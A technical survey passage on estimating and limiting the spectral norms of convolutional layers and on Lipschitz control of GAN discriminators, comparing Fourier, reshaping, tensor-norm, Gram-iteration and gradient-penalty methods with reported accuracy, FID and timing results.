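For the kernel $(1, 1, 1)$ on four pixels, the transform is $3, 1, -1, 1$ and the singular values are $3, 1, 1, 1$.

The method takes two lines of NumPy code. With $c$ input and $c$ output channels, its running time grows as $n^2c^2(c + \log n)$, compared with $n^6c^3$ for decomposing $J$ directly. It is still slow in practice. Delattre and colleagues needed 185 seconds to compute the bound for a ResNet-18 this way.

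Sedghi and colleagues also use the decomposition to impose a hard limit on the singular values. They lower every value above the limit to the limit and transform back, which gives the closest convolution within the limit. The new kernel can be as large as the image, however, so they set all weights outside the original $k \times k$ window to zero, which can raise the norm above the limit again. With a limit of 1, for example, the kernel $(1, 1, 1)$ becomes $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ plus a fourth weight of $-0.5$ for the opposite pixel. Deleting the fourth weight leaves a norm of 1.5. A second pass reduces the norm to 1.125 and a third to 1.03. During training, they run one pass every 100 updates, and each pass starts close to where the previous one ended.

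Ebrahimpour Boroojeny, Telgarsky and Sundaram (2024), in *Spectrum Extraction and Clipping for Implicitly Linear Layers*, object that a convolution cannot have arbitrary singular values. With one channel and circular padding, most of them come in equal pairs. Lowering all large singular values to the same limit preserves these pairs, so the pairing does not prevent this. The obstacle in the four-pixel example is the fixed size of the kernel.

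### Upper bounds without the image size

Singla and Feizi turn the reshaped norm into a guarantee by multiplying it by $k$. They also use three other ways of arranging the kernel as a matrix. $R$ and $S$ both have $kc_{\text{out}}$ rows and $kc_{\text{in}}$ columns, and $U$ has $k^2c_{\text{out}}$ rows and $c_{\text{in}}$ columns. Each arrangement gives a valid bound, so the smallest does too:

$$\|J\|_2 \;\le\; k \,\min\big(\|R\|_2, \|S\|_2, \|T\|_2, \|U\|_2\big) .$$

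Each power iteration on these matrices takes time proportional to $k^2c^2$, regardless of image size, and the program can reuse the vectors from one update to the next.

Singla and Feizi say the bound is within 1.5 times the exact norm in every layer of the trained ResNet-18 except the first, where the bound was 28.9 and the exact norm 15.9, a ratio of 1.8. But in their own figures the ratio reaches 1.55 in three other layers, and it falls to 1.02 in the last. For random kernels, the ratio grew with kernel size, from 1.7 at $3 \times 3$ to 2.6 at $7 \times 7$. The gap could become very small when they penalised the bound during training, because penalising a bound also penalises its looseness.

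Grishina, Gorbunov and Rakhuba (2024), in *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers*, keep the kernel as a four-dimensional array and use its tensor norm,

$$\|K\|_\sigma = \max \Big| \sum_{a,b,p,q} K_{abpq}\, u_a v_b w_p z_q \Big| ,$$

where $u$, $v$, $w$ and $z$ are complex vectors of length one. They prove that

$$\|K\|_\sigma \;\le\; \|J\|_2 \;\le\; k\,\|K\|_\sigma .$$

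The upper bound comes from the Fourier method. Each matrix $P_{uv}$ is the kernel summed against two waves, one vertical and one horizontal. Each wave has $k$ entries of magnitude 1, so its Euclidean length is $\sqrt{k}$. Replacing the waves with arbitrary vectors of that length cannot lower the maximum, so it gives an upper bound. The vectors must be allowed to be complex because the waves are complex, and the paper gives a kernel for which using only real vectors produces a value below the true norm.

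In one dimension the factor is $\sqrt{k}$. The bound is exact for $(1, 1, 1)$, where the best $w$ is a wave. For $(0, 1, 0)$ it gives 1.73 instead of 1. The tensor norm is never larger than the norm of any matrix made by rearranging the kernel, so this bound is at least as tight as the one from four reshapings. On random kernels it was 1% to 13% too high, while the bound from four reshapings was 65% to 165% too high.

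To compute the tensor norm, the program holds three of the vectors fixed, finds the best fourth, and cycles through all four. Each step again takes time proportional to $k^2c^2$. The procedure can stop at a local maximum, so Grishina and colleagues advise several restarts without a good starting point. Both bounds also depend on iterations that approach their targets from below, so a computed bound can fall below the true norm. For one $1 \times 1$ layer, where the four-reshapings bound should be exact, Delattre and colleagues found that the computed bound was 2.03 and the true norm 2.05.

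### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues approach the norm from above by repeatedly squaring the matrix. Starting from $G_1 = G$, they compute $G_{t+1} = G_t^{*} G_t$, where the star denotes the conjugate transpose, and use

$$\|G_t\|_F^{\,2^{1-t}} = \Big( \sum_i \sigma_i^{\,2^t} \Big)^{2^{-t}} \;\ge\; \sigma_1 .$$

Each time the exponent doubles, the largest singular value dominates the sum more, so the bound tightens. For the diagonal matrix with entries 4 and 3, whose spectral norm is 4, the bound falls from 5 to 4.28, 4.05 and then 4.002. On random matrices of 2,000 by 1,000 entries, power iteration underestimated the norm by 3.3% after ten rounds and by 0.14% after a hundred. Ten Gram iterations overestimated it by 0.0007% and took about a fifth as long as the hundred rounds of power iteration.

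Every step multiplies whole matrices, so the method must hold them in memory and cannot work with matrix-vector products alone. For a convolution, it runs on all $n^2$ small Fourier matrices in parallel and takes the largest result. This reduced the time for ResNet-18 from 185 seconds to 0.04 seconds.

The table compares the methods for $c$ input and $c$ output channels. Power iteration here means alternating the convolution with its transpose.

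| Method | Time per step or in total | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Reshaped kernel | $k^2c^2$ | too low by a factor of at most $k$ |
| Four reshapings | $k^2c^2$ | upper bound |
| Tensor norm | $k^2c^2$ | upper bound, always at least as tight as four reshapings |
| Fourier method | $n^2c^2(c + \log n)$ | exact for circular padding |
| Gram iteration | $n^2c^2(c + \log n)$ | approaches the circular norm from above |
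| Power iteration | $n^2k^2c^2$ | approaches the layer's norm from below |

### What padding does to an exact formula

Most image classifiers pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping it around, so the Fourier formula does not give the layer's singular values. With zero padding, the kernel $(1, 1, 1)$ has norm 2.62 on four pixels and 2.99 on 32, while the formula gives 3 in both cases. The edges matter less as the image grows, and *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* (2026) relies on this when it uses the circular norm for zero-padded layers.

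The Fourier formula can also underestimate the norm. The kernel $(1, -1)$ subtracts each pixel's right-hand neighbour from it. On three pixels with zero padding, its norm is 1.80, but the formula gives 1.73. A three-pixel image has only three frequencies, and the kernel's largest response, 2, occurs at a frequency between them. The largest response over all frequencies, including those that do not fit the image, is a safe upper bound for zero padding.

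This matters for Gram iteration, whose guarantee covers the circular norm. Delattre and colleagues write that their bounds for ResNet-18 are always above the zero-padded norms, but their table includes a layer with a bound of 4.39 and a zero-padded norm of 4.41.

For trained networks, the padding error is usually small. In ResNet-18, the circular norms listed by Singla and Feizi exceed the zero-padded norms in Grishina and colleagues by less than 1% in the unstrided layers with 64 and 128 channels, by 2% in those with 256, and by 8% to 10% in those with 512. The error probably grows because the feature maps shrink from 56 pixels across to 7 as the number of channels increases. Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues warn of much larger errors, which increase with the number of channels and kernel size. However, they measured absolute errors on random kernels, whose norms also increase with both.

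Several papers adapt the exact methods to zero padding. *Asymptotic Singular Value Distribution of Linear Convolutional Layers* (2020) adjusts the singular values from the circular case. Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen (2024), in *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings*, run Gram iteration by convolving the kernel with itself, which nearly doubles its width at every step. Their algorithm takes only the kernel as input, so it gives the same result for every image size. For $(1, 1, 1)$ the result is 3, which is a valid bound but not the exact norm for four pixels.

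### What stride does

Stride causes larger errors than padding in ResNet-18. A layer with stride 2 computes only every other output in each direction. This deletes rows from $J$, which can lower its norm but never raise it, as *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information* also notes. For the filter $(1, 1, 1)$ on four wrapped pixels, stride 2 lowers the norm from 3 to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$.

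Singla and Feizi, like Delattre and colleagues, put the exact norm of ResNet-18's first layer at 15.9, but they assume a stride of 1. The layer's stride is 2, for which Grishina and colleagues find a norm of 8.2. The same mistake inflates the norms of three later $3 \times 3$ layers by factors of 1.7 to 1.9. The four errors multiply to a factor of about 11, although none of the methods is loose for the stride it assumes.

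An exact method for strided convolutions took several years to appear. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) stated that there was still no known practical algorithm for listing all the singular values of a strided convolution, and used power iteration for the largest and smallest. *Towards Practical Control of Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (2022) then extended the Fourier method to strides, still assuming circular padding.

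Grishina and colleagues adapt their bound to stride $s$ by treating each block of $s \times s$ pixels as one pixel with $s^2$ times as many channels. This rearrangement of the kernel turns the layer into an ordinary convolution with a smaller window, so the factor $k$ in the bound becomes $k/s$, rounded up. For the first layer of ResNet-18, the factor falls from 7 to 4 and the bound is 14.9, or 1.8 times the true norm. The bound from the four reshapings, which ignores the stride, is 3.5 times the true norm there. In the other layers with windows larger than one pixel, the tensor bound is between 1.01 and 1.43 times the true norm.

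### Automatic differentiation for any linear layer

Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues avoid special formulas altogether. If a layer computes $f(x) = Jx + b$, then

$$\nabla_x \, \tfrac{1}{2}\|f(x) - f(0)\|^2 = J^{\top}J x .$$

Subtracting $f(0)$ removes the bias, so one gradient of this expression is one round of power iteration, and automatic differentiation computes it for any padding and stride. Scaman and Virmaux had used a similar procedure in 2018. The newer method, PowerQR, runs several vectors at once and keeps them perpendicular, so it finds several singular values together. Like the layer penalty, it reuses the vectors from the previous update and needs only one round per update.

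PowerQR also adds $\mu x$ to each result, which the paper describes as making the method more stable and faster. But the eigenvalues of $J^{\top}J$ are never negative, so a positive $\mu$ brings the ratio of the two largest closer to 1 and slows convergence.

To limit the norm, a second algorithm called FastClip takes the leading right singular vector $v_1$ and changes the kernel so that the layer stretches it by the limit $c$ instead of by $\sigma_1$. It does this with gradient steps on

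$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big\| f_{W'}(v_1) - f_W\big(\tfrac{c}{\sigma_1} v_1\big) \big\|^2 ,$$

where $W$ holds the old weights and $W'$ the new ones. Since the steps change only the kernel's own weights, the result is always a convolution with the original window, and nothing has to be cut off afterwards.

For a fully connected layer, a single step of size 1 lowers $\sigma_1$ to exactly $c$. In practice, convolutions needed a slightly smaller step, and the four-pixel example shows why. Each weight acts at four positions, so its gradient is a sum of four terms. With a limit of 1, a step of size 1 turns $(1, 1, 1)$ into $(-1, -1, -1)$, whose norm is still 3. A step of size 1/3 gives three weights of 1/3 and a norm of exactly 1.

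Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues tested FastClip and four other methods on MNIST, in a network with a single convolutional layer. They used four combinations of kernel size, padding and stride, including reflection and replication padding. Only FastClip kept the layer's spectral norm at the target of 1 in all four.

### Whether a tighter norm improves accuracy

Four papers trained the same network with a looser and a tighter layer norm. The table gives each method's test accuracy in per cent at its best reported setting. The first row comes from Sedghi and colleagues, the second from Singla and Feizi, the third from Delattre and colleagues, and the last two from Grishina and colleagues.

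| Network and data | No norm control | Looser norm | Tighter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 93.8 | 94.7 (reshaped kernel) | 94.7 (Fourier) |
| ResNet-32 with weight decay, CIFAR-10 | 92.5 | 93.3 (four reshapings) | 93.3 (Fourier) |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 93.3 | 93.3 (four reshapings) | 93.5 (Gram iteration) |
| ResNet-18 with weight decay, CIFAR-100 | 73.8 | 74.9 (four reshapings) | 75.0 (tensor norm) |
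| ResNet-34, ImageNet | 73.4 | 73.4 (four reshapings) | 73.5 (tensor norm) |

Controlling the norm helped in most cases, by about one point, but estimating it more tightly added at most 0.2. Only the third row has standard deviations, which were 0.08 and 0.15 points over ten runs, so the difference of 0.2 there is probably real. Tightness probably didn't cause it, though, because power iteration through the convolution is also close to the true norm and reached only 93.3%. In the second row, two neighbouring penalty strengths gave 92.9% and 91.9%, so differences of less than a point there mean little.

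The first row suggests why looseness did so little harm. Sedghi and colleagues got their best result with a limit of 0.5 on the exact norm and 0.2 on the reshaped one, a ratio of 2.5. In ResNet-18's $3 \times 3$ layers, the reshaped norm underestimates the exact norm by a range of factors that includes 2.5. Tuning the limit evidently compensated for most of the error, as it does for any bound that is loose by a nearly constant factor.

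Without such a search, errors in the norm do affect accuracy. Delattre and colleagues penalised every layer whose estimated norm exceeded 1. Besides the methods in the table, they tried an older closed-form bound. In a trained ResNet-18, this bound was 1.4 to 7.7 times the true norm for layers with windows larger than one pixel. Penalising with it held the true norms of some layers far below 1, and accuracy fell to 90.7%.

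Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also gave every method a target of 1, on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 that reached 94.8% accuracy without any limit. Dividing the kernels by their reshaped norms left accuracy at 94.8%, while the method of Gouk and colleagues, which rescales by a power iteration estimate of the true norm, lowered it to 90.0%. The reshaped norm did better because it underestimates the true norm, so the actual limit was milder. How a method used the norm mattered more than how exactly it computed it. FastClip also estimates the true norm, but it reached 95.3% by reducing only the singular values above the limit instead of shrinking the whole kernel.

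In another experiment, too, changing what the penalty targets had a larger effect than tightening the estimate. Grishina and colleagues used their tensor norm to penalise the largest deviation of $J^{\top}J$ from the identity matrix, which pulls all the layer's singular values towards 1. On CIFAR-100, this raised accuracy from 73.8% to 76.0%, about twice the gain from penalising the largest singular value alone.

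### Training time

The next table gives seconds per epoch for ResNet-18. The CIFAR-10 times come from Delattre and colleagues and the CIFAR-100 times from Grishina and colleagues, so only times in the same column are comparable.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| No norm control | 11.4 | 141.0 |
| Four reshapings | 38.4 | 143.7 |
| Tensor norm | not tested | 143.6 |
| Gram iteration | 31.9 | out of memory |
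| Power iteration through the convolution | 95.0 | not tested |
| PowerQR clipping, every 50 updates | not tested | 149.6 |
| Fourier method | 6,750 | out of memory |

The four reshapings more than tripled training time on CIFAR-10, where the program ran ten rounds of power iteration per update. They added 2% on CIFAR-100, where it ran one round and reused the vectors. Gram iteration has no vector to reuse and must start again at every update, so the tensor norm has an advantage in training that a comparison of single evaluations would not show.

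The Fourier method slows training less when a program uses it rarely. Singla and Feizi timed an epoch of 10,000 larger images, each 224 pixels across. Clipping every 100 updates raised the time from 50 to 156 seconds, compared with 54 for their own penalty. On small images, Sedghi and colleagues found exact clipping about 25% faster than clipping the reshaped kernel when they clipped after every update. The exact method does more arithmetic, but in many small pieces that a graphics processor can handle at once.

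### A convolution and its batch normalisation as one map

A convolutional layer usually feeds a batch normalisation layer, whose norm after training is its largest channel multiplier. Gouk and colleagues limit this norm separately from the convolution's. As with other misaligned layers, the product of the two norms can then be larger than the norm of the combined map. Suppose a convolution leaves one channel unchanged and shrinks another to a tenth, and the normalisation leaves the first unchanged and multiplies the second by 10. The two norms are 1 and 10, so their product is 10, but the combined map leaves both channels unchanged and has norm 1.

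No activation separates the convolution from the normalisation layer, so their composition is linear plus a constant, and PowerQR can compute its spectral norm directly. Clipping only the convolutions of a ResNet-18 to norm 1 left some compositions with much larger norms, so Ebrahimpour Boroojeny and colleagues also tried clipping the compositions, without clipping the normalisation layers individually.

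The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The CW attack, named after Carlini and Wagner, searches for a small change to the input that causes a misclassification.

| ResNet-18 trained with FastClip | Unaltered images | PGD, 50 steps | CW |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping | 94.8 | 22.2 | 13.9 |
| Convolutions only | 95.3 | 24.5 | 24.3 |
| Convolutions and normalisation, separately | 90.6 | 26.0 | 41.5 |
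| Convolutions and their compositions | 94.6 | 25.0 | 33.8 |
| Convolutions, with normalisation removed | 92.1 | 41.4 | 56.3 |

Clipping the compositions gave four points more clean accuracy than clipping the normalisation layers separately. Accuracy under PGD was the same for both methods within the spread between runs, but separate clipping gave higher accuracy under CW. Both networks were much less robust than the one without batch normalisation. The norms of the compositions were still approaching the target of 1 during training, since this version used a smaller step size and clipped only every 500 updates. A longer or better-tuned run might close some of the gap. A second architecture, Deep Layer Aggregation, could not be trained without batch normalisation. Clipping its compositions raised accuracy under CW from 17.1% to 28.2% and lowered clean accuracy by half a point.

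Lowering the limit on layer norms can also have a drawback in ensembles. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks without batch normalisation. As the limit fell, each network became more robust, but an attack designed for one network succeeded against the others more often.

### From layer norms to the whole network

Small errors in the layer norms compound when the norms are multiplied. Delattre and colleagues compared bounds for several whole networks with those from 100 rounds of power iteration per layer. Gram iteration gave a bound 1.5 times as high for ResNet-18 and 1.9 times as high for ResNet-152, mostly because of the difference between circular and zero padding. With the four reshapings, the factors were about 88 and 84,000, and with the older closed-form bound they were $10^{10}$ and $10^{96}$.

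But the product of exact layer norms is still a loose bound. For ResNet-50, replacing the four reshapings with Gram iteration lowers the bound by a factor of about 2,000, or three orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh measured a gap of about 40 orders of magnitude between the product bound and the largest Jacobian norm for this architecture. Most of that gap comes from multiplying norms across layers, so better norms for single layers don't reduce it.

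Computing the norm of consecutive linear layers together, instead of multiplying their separate norms, removes some of the looseness in the bound, but only up to the next activation. After that, the slope depends on the input image, and continuing the computation for a particular image gives the norm of the Jacobian at that image.

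## GAN discriminators: layer limits against gradient penalties

If a network has only one output, its Jacobian is a single row, the gradient $\nabla D(x)$. A matrix with one row has at most one non-zero singular value, so its spectral and Frobenius norms both equal the length of the gradient. One backward pass gives this length exactly, without power iteration. Discriminators in generative adversarial networks are the best-known single-output networks, but the looser layer-by-layer method became the common one for them.

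A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator turns random numbers into images. The discriminator scores both real and generated images, and should give the real ones higher scores. The generator improves its images by following the gradient of the discriminator's score with respect to the pixels.

How well the generator learns therefore depends on the discriminator's slope. Very steep slopes make the generator's updates erratic, and flat regions give it no gradient to follow. Early in training, the sets of real and generated images may not overlap. A discriminator can then separate them perfectly and still be flat at every image, and Miyato and colleagues explain that the generator stops learning when this happens. A limit on the slope forces the score to change gradually between the two sets, which leaves a gradient to follow.

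Measuring the exact slope takes little computation, but penalising it takes more because the program has to differentiate the gradient's length with respect to the weights. This means backpropagating through a backward pass, which requires the program to keep the record of the first computation, according to *Revisiting GAN with Bayes-Optimal Discrimination* (2025).

### The gradient penalty

The penalty comes from the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator estimates how far apart the real and generated images are. The Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is mass times distance. A duality theorem expresses it as the largest difference in average score that a 1-Lipschitz function can produce:

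$$\max_{\mathrm{Lip}(D)\le 1}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,D(x) - \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\,D(\tilde x) .$$

If a real image and a generated image are a distance of 3 apart, the best discriminator rises with slope 1 from the generated image to the real one, so its outputs for the two images differ by 3.

The original Wasserstein GAN enforced the limit by clipping every weight to a small range. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, found that clipped discriminators learned overly simple functions. In a discriminator with 12 layers, gradients grew or shrank exponentially from layer to layer. They replaced clipping with the penalty

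$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big(\|\nabla D(\hat x)\| - 1\big)^2, \qquad \hat x = \epsilon x + (1-\epsilon)\tilde x ,$$

where $x$ is a real image, $\tilde x$ a generated one and $\epsilon$ a random number between 0 and 1. Each $\hat x$ is a blend of the two images.

Unlike the Jacobian penalties for classifiers, this penalty also raises slopes below 1. Gulrajani and colleagues justify the target slope of 1 by proving that an optimal discriminator has that slope almost everywhere along the lines between matched real and generated images. The proof applies to pairs matched by optimal transport, but the program pairs images at random because finding the best matching would take too long.

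"Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs" weights the gradient penalty by $\lambda = 10$ in all experiments and updates the discriminator five times per generator update. Of 200 randomly chosen architectures, 189 reached a modest image-quality score with the penalty, compared with 42 under standard GAN training.

### Spectral normalisation

Miyato and colleagues avoid differentiating a gradient by computing the discriminator's output with $\bar W = W/\sigma_1(W)$, where $W$ is the ordinary weight matrix stored for each layer. They estimate $\sigma_1$ in the same way as for the layer penalty.

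Luo and colleagues call this implicit regularisation, since the loss has no added term. The gradient does acquire one, however. If $G$ is the gradient of the discriminator's objective with respect to $\bar W$, then the gradient with respect to $W$ is

$$\frac{1}{\sigma_1}\big(G - \mu\, u_1 v_1^{\top}\big), \qquad \mu = \sum_{i,j} G_{ij}\bar W_{ij} .$$

The second term acts on the leading singular direction, as the layer penalty does, but its strength $\mu$ adapts to the data. The coefficient $\mu$ measures how much scaling up the layer would improve the discriminator's objective, and subtracting the term removes that improvement.

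For convolutions, the commonly used method of Miyato and colleagues normalises by the norm of the reshaped kernel, which can underestimate the true norm. Their smaller discriminator has four $3 \times 3$ layers with stride 1 and three $4 \times 4$ layers with stride 2. The underestimate is at most a factor of 3 for each $3 \times 3$ layer and 2 for each $4 \times 4$ layer, so the product bound after normalisation can be as high as $3^4 \times 2^3 = 648$, much looser than the bound of 1 that the method's derivation suggests.

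### The scores of 2018

Researchers usually judge generated images with a classifier trained on ImageNet. The Inception score is high when the classifier gives one class a high probability for each image and the images cover many classes. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares the mean and covariance of the classifier's features for real and generated images, and a lower FID is better. The table gives results that Miyato and colleagues reported for their smaller architecture.

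| Loss and control | CIFAR-10 Inception | CIFAR-10 FID | STL-10 Inception | STL-10 FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein, weight clipping | 6.41 | 42.6 | 7.57 | 64.2 |
| Wasserstein, gradient penalty | 6.68 | 40.2 | 8.42 | 55.1 |
| Standard, gradient penalty | 6.93 | 37.7 | not listed | not listed |
| Standard, orthonormal penalty | 7.40 | 29.0 | 8.56 | 46.7 |
| Standard, spectral normalisation | 7.42 | 29.3 | 8.28 | 53.1 |

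When both methods used the same loss, which is the fairest comparison, spectral normalisation had an FID 8.4 points lower than the gradient penalty on CIFAR-10. On STL-10, the only gradient-penalty result uses the Wasserstein loss, and each method did better on at least one measure. The orthonormal penalty, which pulls all the singular values of each layer towards 1, did about as well as spectral normalisation on CIFAR-10 and better on STL-10.

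Spectral normalisation was also less sensitive to optimiser settings. Miyato and colleagues tried six, three with high learning rates, and the Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty failed in those three. They attribute the failures to the penalty's dependence on the generated images, which change throughout training. The experiment can't confirm this, because the two methods also differed in their loss and in whether they pushed low slopes up.

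### Time and tuning

On CIFAR-10, spectral normalisation took 10% to 20% longer than weight normalisation, which only rescales the rows of each matrix. The gradient penalty took much longer. Wu, Shuai and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, later timed discriminator updates for a ResNet on an NVIDIA RTX 2080 Ti. They measured 15.7 updates per second without regularisation, 14.4 with spectral normalisation and 7.7 with the gradient penalty. Spectral normalisation added 9% to the time for an update, and the gradient penalty roughly doubled it.

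The gradient penalty also needs more tuning. In *A Large-Scale Study on Regularization and Normalization in GANs*, Kurach, Lucic and colleagues (2018) trained one ResNet architecture with the same loss on images of faces and bedrooms, using settings from the literature and an automated search. The gradient penalty took at least six attempts to reach an FID below 100, while spectral normalisation gave a better result after two. The researchers counted attempts rather than hours, so spectral normalisation's faster updates are an additional advantage.

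These experiments show that spectral normalisation, the looser method, needs less computation than the gradient penalty, both per update and in the search for settings. They do not show which method is better when computation is plentiful. Kurach and colleagues expected the penalised models to improve with another 100,000 steps. They recommended spectral normalisation when computation is limited, and adding the gradient penalty when more is available.

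### The size of the gradients

*Why Spectral Normalization Stabilizes GANs* (Lin, Sekar and Fanti, 2020) proposes that layer limits stabilise training by keeping the gradients from exploding or vanishing. The gradient for one layer's weights is the outer product of the signal entering the layer and the signal propagated back to its output. If no layer can lengthen a vector, this product has a norm of at most $\|x\|$ for a ReLU discriminator with input $x$ and no biases. Limiting the discriminator's slope with respect to its input does not guarantee a bound on the weight gradients.

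The guarantee is weaker for convolutions, where the reshaped norm allows a factor of up to several hundred. In practice, though, normalisation kept the gradients of all layers within the bound in a GAN trained on MNIST. Without it, some layers had extremely large gradients throughout training.

A more accurate norm can produce worse images because it can make gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that dividing by the convolution's true norm instead of the reshaped norm made the gradients vanish and gave worse images. When they multiplied each correctly normalised layer by 1.75, the image scores and gradient sizes became similar to those with the reshaped norm.

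A modest factor between the reshaped norm and the true norm matters so much because it compounds across layers. Suppose a $3 \times 3$ layer has $c$ input and $c$ output channels, where $c$ is large and the weights are independent and random with standard deviation $s$. Ignoring the image's edges, the layer multiplies the length of a typical signal by about $3s\sqrt{c}$. The reshaped norm is about $4s\sqrt{c}$ and the true norm about $6s\sqrt{c}$. Dividing by the reshaped norm shrinks a typical signal to 3/4 of its length, while dividing by the true norm halves it. After seven such layers, 13% of the length remains with the reshaped norm and 0.8% with the true norm, before the activations reduce it further.

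Lin and colleagues also tried averaging the norms of two reshapings, one with a row per output channel and one with a row per input channel, and scaling the average by a tuned constant. The table gives FIDs. CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits.

| Normalisation | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | CelebA | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reshaping | 31.4 | 44.4 | 9.4 | 75.1 |
| One reshaping, scaled | 29.3 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 73.2 |
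| Two reshapings | 26.9 | 43.0 | 9.1 | 265.2 |
| Two reshapings, scaled | 26.9 | 42.9 | 9.1 | 69.0 |

On ImageNet, the averaged norm failed because gradients vanished, and scaling by a constant fixed this. The two runs differ only in that constant, so comparing them isolates the effect of scale. The scaled methods also have an extra parameter to tune, which may account for some of their smaller gains. Lin and colleagues caution that gradient control is probably not the only reason for the method's success.

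An experiment in the appendix of Miyato and colleagues supports that caution. They trained a Wasserstein GAN with the gradient penalty and gave each spectrally normalised layer a trainable multiplier. The layers then had no fixed limit, so only the gradient penalty controlled the slope. Spectral normalisation still lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 40.1 to 32.0, while weight normalisation with the same kind of multiplier raised it to 42.4. On a ResNet, spectral normalisation improved the FID by only 0.9. At least in the smaller network, then, part of the benefit of spectral normalisation comes from how it changes the training of the weights, even when it doesn't bound the function.

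### Normalising the whole discriminator

Wu and colleagues tested whether the looseness itself is harmful. They leave the layers unrestricted and divide the discriminator's output by a quantity that includes its exact slope:

$$\hat D(x) = \frac{D(x)}{\|\nabla D(x)\| + |D(x)|} .$$

Inside a linear region of a ReLU network, $\|\nabla D\|$ is constant, and differentiating the fraction gives

$$\|\nabla \hat D(x)\| = \left(\frac{\|\nabla D(x)\|}{\|\nabla D(x)\| + |D(x)|}\right)^2 \le 1 .$$

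The proof doesn't apply at the boundaries between regions. Suppose $D$ has one input, and its slope changes from 1 to 3 at a point where $D = 1$. Then $\hat D$ jumps from $1/2$ to $1/4$, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. Wu and colleagues nevertheless describe the limit as holding for the whole discriminator. *GraN-GAN* (2021), which introduced a similar normalisation, states that this normalisation does not make the discriminator globally Lipschitz. In that paper's measurements, however, the output changed at a moderate rate over fairly large distances.

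The next table compares gradient normalisation with Wu and colleagues' own implementation of spectral normalisation.

| Architecture and data | Spectral, Inception | Spectral, FID | Gradient, Inception | Gradient, FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, CIFAR-10 | 7.86 | 22.67 | 7.71 | 23.52 |
| Small network, STL-10 | 8.87 | 35.10 | 9.00 | 32.41 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 8.48 | 16.59 | 8.49 | 15.33 |
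| ResNet, STL-10 | 9.18 | 31.85 | 9.60 | 28.12 |

The tighter method had a lower FID in three of the four settings, by 1.3 to 3.7 points. In the fourth, its FID was slightly higher, by about the spread between runs. It ran 6.5 discriminator updates per second, so each update took 2.2 times as long as with spectral normalisation. In BigGAN, a larger model that generates images of a requested class, replacing spectral normalisation in the discriminator lowered the FID on CIFAR-10 from 14.7 to 10.1.

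Of these experiments, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of tightness, because both methods change the discriminator wherever the program evaluates it. It still doesn't isolate that effect fully, because gradient normalisation also keeps the output between $-1$ and 1, and Wu and colleagues doubled the discriminator's learning rate for the ResNets and BigGAN.

The difference was larger with the Wasserstein loss. Across 50,000 real and 50,000 generated images, the steepest slope of the spectrally normalised discriminators was far below 1 and fell further as depth increased from three layers to nine. The images generated with these discriminators were also poor. With gradient normalisation, the slope did not depend on depth and the images were better. This is consistent with the product bound becoming looser as depth increases.

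But a slope that is too small by the same factor everywhere only rescales the Wasserstein loss, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. The failure could therefore come from vanishing gradients rather than the small slope itself. Multiplying the normalised layers by a constant, as Lin and colleagues did, would help distinguish the two explanations. The failure also does not always occur, since Kurach and colleagues found that spectral normalisation improved Wasserstein GANs on faces and bedrooms.

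### The smaller singular values

Spectral normalisation divides all the singular values of a layer by the same number, so their ratios stay the same. In *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, Sanyal, Torr and Dokania also limit the layer's stable rank, $\|W\|_F^2/\|W\|_2^2$, with negligible extra computation. After spectral normalisation, their method separates the leading component $u_1v_1^{\top}$ from the rest of the matrix. If the rest has a Frobenius norm above $\sqrt{r-1}$, the method shrinks it to that value, which makes the stable rank equal to the chosen limit $r$.

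On CIFAR-10, capping the stable rank at 70% of its largest possible value raised the Inception score from 8.22 to 8.53 and lowered the FID from 20.7 to 19.8. This 0.9-point improvement in FID is smaller than the 1.0-point difference between the 20.7 baseline and the 21.7 that Miyato and colleagues reported for spectral normalisation. On CIFAR-100, the FID improved from 23.2 to 19.6, but the Inception score fell slightly.

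These results complicate Miyato and colleagues' argument that their method lets a discriminator use many features, because a layer can keep its smaller singular values large without exceeding the limit. Weight normalisation, by contrast, fixes the sum of the squared singular values, so a layer can stretch one direction more only by stretching others less. But moderately shrinking the smaller singular values improved most scores, and the orthonormal penalty, which makes all the singular values equal, also did well, so discriminators can evidently work well with a wide range of singular values.

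Sanyal and colleagues also measured how fast the discriminator's score changes between 2,000 pairs of real and generated images. Lower caps on the stable rank led to lower slopes. As the cap was lowered, the Inception score improved at first, but at a cap of 10% it dropped sharply and the slopes collapsed towards zero. Discriminators with a cap of 70% had higher slopes than those trained with the gradient penalty, and their generators produced better images. A lower measured slope therefore does not reliably indicate a better discriminator.

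### Gradient penalties at real and generated images

Recent work has made a stronger case for the exact method by changing its target and the inputs at which it acts. Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, penalise the squared slope itself:

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\|\nabla D(x)\|^2 + \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\|\nabla D(\tilde x)\|^2 .$$

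A zero-centred gradient penalty pushes the discriminator's slope toward 0 instead of 1. Once the generator matches the data, any remaining slope would push it away again, so a penalty with a target of 1 prevents training from settling. The early comparisons with spectral normalisation used a target of 1, so they tested exact measurement of the slope together with this flaw.

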